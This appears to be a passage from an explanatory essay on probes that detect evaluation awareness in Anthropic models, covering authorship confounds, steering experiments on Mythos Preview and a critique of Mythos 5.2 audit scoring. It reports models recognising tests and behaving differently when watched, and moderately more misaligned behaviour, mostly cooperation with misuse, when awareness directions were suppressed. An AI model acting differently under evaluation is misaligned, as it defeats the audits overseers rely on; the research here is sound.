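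The baseline also varied. Anthropic compared audits built from real sessions with the original sessions, which Sonnet 5 hadn't written. The probes gave these sessions higher scores than real sessions that Sonnet 5 had written, while the model's own ratings were lower for them. Anthropic attributes the disagreement between its two methods to this difference in who wrote the sessions. The difference could also hide the model's awareness that it is being tested. Suppose awareness raises the probe score by one point, and reading another model's text does too. If the model recognised an audit as a test and had written the text itself, the audit would score the same as a real session written by another model, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

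Other work gives some support to the realist's premises. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation-awareness probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct transferred between different evaluation and deployment prompts. It also says that asking the model is a poor check because the question itself may suggest that it is being tested.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Researchers suppressed three similar directions during audits. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly through cooperation with human misuse. Control directions, made from unrelated contrasts such as a train arriving or leaving, had smaller effects or none that was statistically significant. This suggests that the model used something along the awareness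 directions. But Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, so applying the result even to the released version assumes that later training didn't change the variable. Applying it to Sonnet 5, a different model, requires further assumptions.

The Mythos Preview audits also show that tools for the same concept can give different results. Anthropic found its awareness probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with a second tool, which describes activations in ordinary language. The second tool and the model's own statements together indicated awareness in 7.6% of audit turns. The second tool flagged only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions. That record is useful, but Anthropic notes that false alarms might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

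In the same system card, Anthropic uses a realist argument more openly for another set of probes, which detect emotion concepts such as sadness. Steering along these probes' directions changes the model's preferences and behaviour in matching ways, so Anthropic treats the readings as evidence about states that affect the output, and not just about the sentiment of the text. But the probes respond to the emotions of any character, including the user or someone in a story, so a high reading for sadness doesn't show that the model represents itself as sad, even if the probe tracks a real variable.

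Anthropic makes stronger claims in later audits about how awareness affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives 43% of audit transcripts an evaluation-awareness score of at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge assigns the score. A 6 means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Repeating the same audits with the awareness directions suppressed in the released model would give an estimate, as long as suppressing control directions didn't have the same effect.
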